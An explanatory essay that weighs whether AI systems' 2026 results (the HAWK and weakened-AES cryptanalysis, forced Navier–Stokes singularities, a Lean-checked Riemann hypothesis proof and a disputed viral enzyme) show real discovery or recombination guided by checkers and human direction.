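When a model solves a problem that had no published answer, critics have much less reason to suspect that its training text contained the answer than when it does well on a test. In 2026 language models helped settle several open problems, including the most famous one in mathematics, so the dispute is now mainly about how they did it.

### Sutton on novelty and quality

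In a June 2026 talk, Sutton argued that a system trained only to imitate examples can't make real discoveries. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks a language model's good output usually gets its quality from the texts it learned from. He thinks output that goes beyond those texts is new but not good, and that people call it hallucination when it concerns facts.

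According to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), Sutton thinks discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that a pure generative model lacks the evaluation. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is right, and a checker accepts every right proposal and a fraction $q$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proposals that are right is

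$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999\,q}.$$

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong proposals, only 2% of the proposals it accepts are right, but if it accepts one in a million wrong proposals, 99.9% are right. The same generator is therefore nearly useless or very productive depending on the checker.

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A language model with fixed parameters wrote short programs, an evaluator scored them, and the best ones went back into the prompt. After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in a certain eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496.

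Sutton accepts that such systems can produce work that is both new and good. His examples are AlphaProof, which searches for proofs that a computer can check, AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by scoring variants, and the coding agent Claude Code. The Context objects that exempting these systems makes his distinction less clear. The objection is a good one, because Claude Code is a language model that can run programs and see whether they work, and developers can give almost any language model the same tools. Sutton's argument may be right about a model that imitates without checking its work, but the leading developers no longer use models that way.

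### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack. They had not established whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that an attacker could efficiently find.

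Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes. For HAWK-256, a small version meant to challenge attackers, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. That would remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was that it was more efficient than the alternatives.

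The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another later found a way to use it.

The attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

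On the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judges that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" but applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so finding the right combination of tools can't have been trivial. But Green points out that too few people study such problems for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist. The model may have succeeded partly because few people had looked for such attacks.

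### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force, such as stirring. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that, with no outside force, a smooth flow always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a repeating box. Statements C and D are that a smooth starting flow and a smooth force can produce a breakdown in those same two settings.

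On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. A shrinking vortex then reaches unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to choose a flow that becomes infinitely fast and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will normally become infinite too. The agents had to find a flow for which the enormous terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

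This result does not show that a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved the unforced case in November, again with a great deal of AI help.

The strategy behind the forced results came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Tao (2026) explained that the slowly varying layers amplify the finer ones until the finer ones dominate, just in time for the next step. By 2023 the pair had constructed a singularity in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but adding up the layers made the force rough. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*,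 OpenAI and Alpöge and Buckmaster's team relied heavily on this work, and the AI systems helped with the missing step of making the force smooth.

OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved the unforced Euler problem, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They used another AI system to collect the groups' best ideas, which they then passed on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

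The work's independence is harder to establish. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour about progress by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had used its products for their own research. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's, while the Euler proof used totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Euler proof is therefore better evidence of what the model could do without their ideas.

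### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals $\sum 1/n^s$ where that sum converges and extends to other complex numbers $s$. The hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from an easily described set, have real part 1/2. This puts a tight limit on how irregular the primes can be. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it, then

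$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for all $x$ above 2,657. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and this formula guarantees that the estimate is wrong by at most 1.1 million.

Alpöge's proof with Claude derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a similar problem over finite number systems. In simplified form, the method bounds the number of solutions $N$ of an equation by constructing a non-zero polynomial of degree $d$ that has every solution as a root repeated $m$ times. Such a polynomial has at most $d$ roots, counting repeats, so $N \le d/m$. For example, if $d = 1{,}050$ and $m = 10$, there are at most 105 solutions.

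The repeats make the bound tight, and mathematicians find them by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, says he had been combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, one of them new, and found the right analogous setting for the full problem. This led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge singles out the length of the chain as Claude's idea. Claude suggested about $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over numbers up to $X$, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand links.

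Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days, so Claude had unusually good guidance. But he says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. The route to the proof also had an outside source, a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6. Alpöge's timeline starts with that result and ends with the proof on November 16.

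The proof appeared only in Lean, at about 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all of it, checked that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker, with no errors. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's certification that the statement and the proof are correct. Colleagues of Alpöge at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

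People still don't understand the proof well. Rubinstein's explanatory draft is 265 pages long and leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved in ordinary mathematical language. After a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, which links number theory to highly symmetric functions. The ingredients therefore seem to be mostly known, though the long chain of theta lifts may be a new idea.

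### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. About 950 agents took part in the search, and Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

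Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, said that a team there had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published the work but had shared it with Claude. Mestre called the two findings essentially the same, as Katie Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

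If Anthropic is right, Claude agents independently reached a result that had taken specialists years, which would be impressive even though the result wasn't new. But outsiders can't confirm how the agents reached it, so this case adds little to the evidence from mathematics.

### No answer to copy

If the fit claim means that models can only reproduce answers already in their data, the proofs and the HAWK attack show it is false. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. Even if OpenAI's model learned something from Alpöge and Buckmaster, it could not have copied a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem from them, because they had not yet solved it.

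The proofs arguably still resemble the training data, because they use the same kinds of reasoning as published mathematics. But being limited to proofs that resemble the training data in this way is not much of a limit if they include one that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859.

A better objection is that the successes may be the famous problems that happen to suit AI. OpenAI tried its agents on all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to only one, the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, answers that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

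This meets only part of the first section's test for the ceiling claim. The test also required that scale alone take the same method past the limit, but Claude was also trained with reinforcement learning and had tools and an expert collaborator.

### Recombination, search or new concepts?

Anyone who combined the existing literature well enough might have been able to get these results. This explanation fits HAWK best. It also fits much of the work on fluids, since Tao describes the strategy for the unforced Navier–Stokes proof as one of the expected paths. But combining known techniques can be very hard. With 1,000 techniques, there are $10^{15}$ ways to choose five in sequence, and nearly all of them are useless. Mathematicians also do much of their best work by combining known techniques, so this explanation doesn't by itself show that models are less capable than people.

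These discoveries may have depended mostly on a reliable checker. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results (lemmas), and a model has a 10% chance of proving each one per attempt. If the model can check each lemma as it goes, it needs about 1,000 lemma attempts on average, compared with $10^{100}$ attempts at the whole proof if it can check only the finished proof. This may explain why thousands of agents can achieve what one can't. But the proof checker Lean confirms only that a lemma is true, not that it helps prove the theorem, so something else has to choose the lemmas.

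The history of the Riemann hypothesis supports this. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude attempted the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the proved share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The proof checker Lean was available then too, so a checker was not enough. By November the model, the guidance and the known mathematics may all have improved, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

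The models might instead have formed new concepts. A small example is in the other half of Anthropic's work on cryptography, an attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Earlier attacks had to try 256 values at one stage. Claude devised a kind of fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever value is right, so the attacker no longer has to guess. Finding a quantity that doesn't change is an old strategy, but this quantity seems to be new. Together with other improvements, it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The long chain of theta lifts could be a much more important new concept, though Alpöge and Claude reached it together.

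Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that a formally checked answer isn't a full solution, because mathematicians also want a proof they can understand and build on. They add that mathematics includes forming new concepts and theories, not just solving problems. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. These are good reasons not to call mathematics solved, but they don't show that the models lack concepts, because a proof can contain a new concept before anyone has understood it.

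Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Tracing the ideas.** Rubinstein's draft includes a list of the published results that the Riemann proof uses. Mathematicians could look for definitions in the short version that have no published ancestor, then rewrite the proof without them. If it became many times longer, those definitions would be doing real conceptual work.

- **Removing the literature.** Researchers could train a model on text from before Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation and give it the forced Navier–Stokes problem. This would be a smaller version of the 1911 test. Success would show that the model didn't need his strategy.

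- **Changing the search.** They could give a weaker model the same checker and far more attempts, and give the stronger model no checker. If the weaker model caught up, search would explain most of the success.

- **Watching for reuse.** If mathematicians use an idea from one of these proofs to solve unrelated problems, it will be hard to dismiss as a lucky combination.

Recombination, guided by good judgement and backed by reliable checking, currently seems the best explanation for most of these results. The Riemann proof is the most likely exception, but nobody yet understands it well enough to know whether it is one.

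### When checking is slow

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most AI-enabled discoveries in recent months have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. The cases here vary a good deal in how long they take to check.

| Result | Time to find | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | 60 hours, including verification | About 4 hours to run the code |
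| Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours | 17 hours to translate into Lean and verify |
| Attack on weakened AES | About a week | Nearly a month for two researchers |
| Enzyme system | 21 hours | Function still unknown in early October |

The AES attack is evidence that models can make progress without a complete automatic check. The attack would take about $2^{89}$ operations, so nobody can run it. Claude could test parts of the idea by computer, but people had to judge the whole argument. Green finds that models are much better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones, which makes human attention more necessary.

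In biology, a computer can find an unusual pattern in DNA within a day, but only experiments can establish what the enzyme does. The protein designs in the previous section also had to be tested in the laboratory, and most of the designs failed. Models can still be useful in such fields if they propose good candidates often enough to justify the cost of testing. Claims are even harder to test in fields such as history or long-term economic policy, since nobody can rerun the events, and none of these discoveries shows that models can succeed there.

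Even when results can be checked, people may not be able to check them as fast as AI produces them. At the rate of the AES attack, a researcher needs about eight weeks to check one week of Claude's work, so a laboratory that ran Claude continuously would need about eight people to check its results.
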